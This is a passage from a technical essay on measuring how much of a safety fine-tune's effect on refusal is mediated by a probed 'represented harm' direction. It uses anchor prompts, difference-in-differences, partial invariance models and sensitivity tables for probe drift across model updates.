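An anonymous submission that Shire and Kim describe studies probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. It proves that no map calculated from unlabelled scores alone can give correct probabilities after every possible update. This comes close to the general point that determining how much of the change in scores is real requires information from outside the scores.

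### Prompts on which the mediator should not change

Anchor prompts, in the psychometric sense, can supply that information. The researcher measures how far the scores move on prompts where the treatment should leave the mediator alone, and subtracts this from the movement on the prompts under study:

estimated *a* = (change on study prompts − change on anchor prompts) / λ

In the refusal example with a one-point level shift, the proxy rises from 2 to 5 on harmful prompts and from −2 to −1 on bread recipes. The estimate is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, which is correct. If the treatment had also raised represented harm by 0.1 on the recipes, the proxy would have risen by 1.4 points on them. The estimate would then be 0.4, and the estimated mediated effect would be 0.16 instead of 0.20.

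This is a difference-in-differences design, which economists use to remove changes that two groups share. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) proposes one for comparing base models with their aligned versions. Giving a chat template only to the aligned model also shifts its activations. Removing this effect lowered a measure of how many directions the activation change occupies by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9 in three model families. Anchor prompts cancel a formatting effect only if they have the same format as the study prompts and the format affects activations in the same way on both sets of prompts.

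A few badly chosen anchors can make a threshold nearly useless, even though they barely change an average. Shire and Kim replaced ten of their 1,000 stored prompts with the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest. The re-set threshold then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts, because a 1% threshold depends on the top ten scores. If the mediator instead rose by 0.5 on ten of 1,000 anchors, the average over all 1,000 would rise by 0.005, and the error in the mediated effect would be 0.002.

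Harmless anchors cannot be used to detect a changed loading, because M is zero on them. If the loading also rises from 4 to 5, the harmful study prompts score 6.5 in the treated network, and the formula gives (4.5 − 1)/4 = 0.875. The researcher needs a second set of anchors, on which M stays at 1. In the treated network, these would score 4 and the recipes −1, so the new loading is 5 and the new intercept is −1. This puts M for the study prompts at (6.5 + 1)/5 = 1.5, the correct value. But if the treatment trains a network on harmful requests, it is hard to identify harmful prompts whose representation it certainly did not change. Blatant requests on topics absent from the training data are perhaps the best candidates.

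### Models that leave some parameters free

With several probes, the researcher can use anchors in a partial invariance model, which holds only some loadings and intercepts equal across the networks. Georgeson and colleagues note that the intercepts of eight questionnaire items had risen in the depression trial mentioned earlier. A partial invariance model would let those eight intercepts differ and estimate the change in depression on the scale set by the remaining items.

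For probes that all read the same network, it is safer to let every intercept differ and to fix the mediator's average on the anchor prompts instead. If the loadings are equal, the expected change in probe k is

Δτ_k on the anchor prompts

Δτ_k + λ_k a on the study prompts

Subtracting the first from the second leaves λ_k a, so each probe gives its own estimate of *a*. In the earlier example, four rescaled probes rose by 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. If they rose by 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0 on the anchors, all four estimates would be 0.1. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one probe has drifted by different amounts on the two kinds of prompt, or its loading has changed.

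This model can handle a level shift that all the probes share, which the usual invariance tests cannot detect. But it still depends on the anchor prompts, because the intercepts absorb any true change in the mediator on those prompts, and *a* then excludes it. Freeing parameters also makes the estimate less precise. If the researcher uses no anchor prompts and frees three of four equally noisy probes, the estimate of *a* uses only the fourth, and the estimate's standard error can double.

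### How large a shift would cancel the effect

When no anchor is fully convincing, the researcher can report how the conclusion depends on the unknown shift. Suppose the harmful prompts' average score rises from 2 to 5, with a loading of 4, *b* = 0.4 and a total effect of 0.30. If the loading has not changed, the mediated effect is

0.4 × (3 − Δτ) / 4 = 0.30 − 0.10Δτ

The mediated effect reaches zero when Δτ = 3, the whole observed rise in the score. This holds for any value of *b*, because the effect is zero whenever *a* is zero.

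Whether a shift of 3 points is plausible depends on the treatment. The shifts in the table are the earlier rough conversions of Shire and Kim's results into units of represented harm, multiplied by this probe's loading. Some may be too large because they count the entire change in Shire and Kim's scores as drift.

| Assumed Δτ, in points | Update with a shift of about this size | Mediated effect | Direct effect |
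|---|---|---|---|
| −1.3 | Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.43 | −0.13 |
| −0.3 | Preference training of Tulu 3 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| 0 | None assumed | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1.4 | Safety fine-tune of Mistral-7B, low estimate | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 2.1 | Safety fine-tune of Mistral-7B, high estimate | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 2.7 | Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 0.03 | 0.27 |

For a treatment like Tulu 3's preference training, a shift would have to be about ten times the one observed to cancel the effect. For safety training that starts from a base model, a shift of 2.1 points would remove 70% of the effect, so the researcher could say little about how much of the treatment's effect passes through represented harm. Assuming no shift would be hard to defend. Georgeson and colleagues cite a review of human studies on response shift in quality-of-life measures, which found recalibration in 85% of the studies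 it examined.

Because of sampling error, a result that looks highly significant could lose its significance before the shift, Δτ, accounts for the whole rise. If the standard error of the mediated effect is 0.03, the 95% confidence interval includes zero once Δτ reaches about 2.4 points.

A change in the loading lowers it further. If represented harm on the harmful prompts is still 1, their score in the treated network is −2 + Δτ + λ₁. Setting this equal to the observed 5 gives

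Δτ + λ₁ = 7

A shift of 3 points is needed to cancel the effect with the old loading of 4, compared with 2 points for a loading of 5 and none for a loading of 7. If the harm direction turns by 30° and the loading falls to 3.46, the required shift rises to 3.54 points, because the weaker probe misses part of the true change.

Anchors that are only roughly right can still narrow the range. Suppose the proxy rises by one point on the bread recipes, and the researcher assumes that represented harm on them rose by between 0 and 0.1. If the loading is still 4, Δτ lies between 0.6 and 1, and the mediated effect is between 0.20 and 0.24. If the loading could be between 3.5 and 5, the range for the mediated effect widens to between 0.08 and 0.33. The researcher could then conclude that some of the effect passes through represented harm, but could not tell whether it is about a quarter or all of it.
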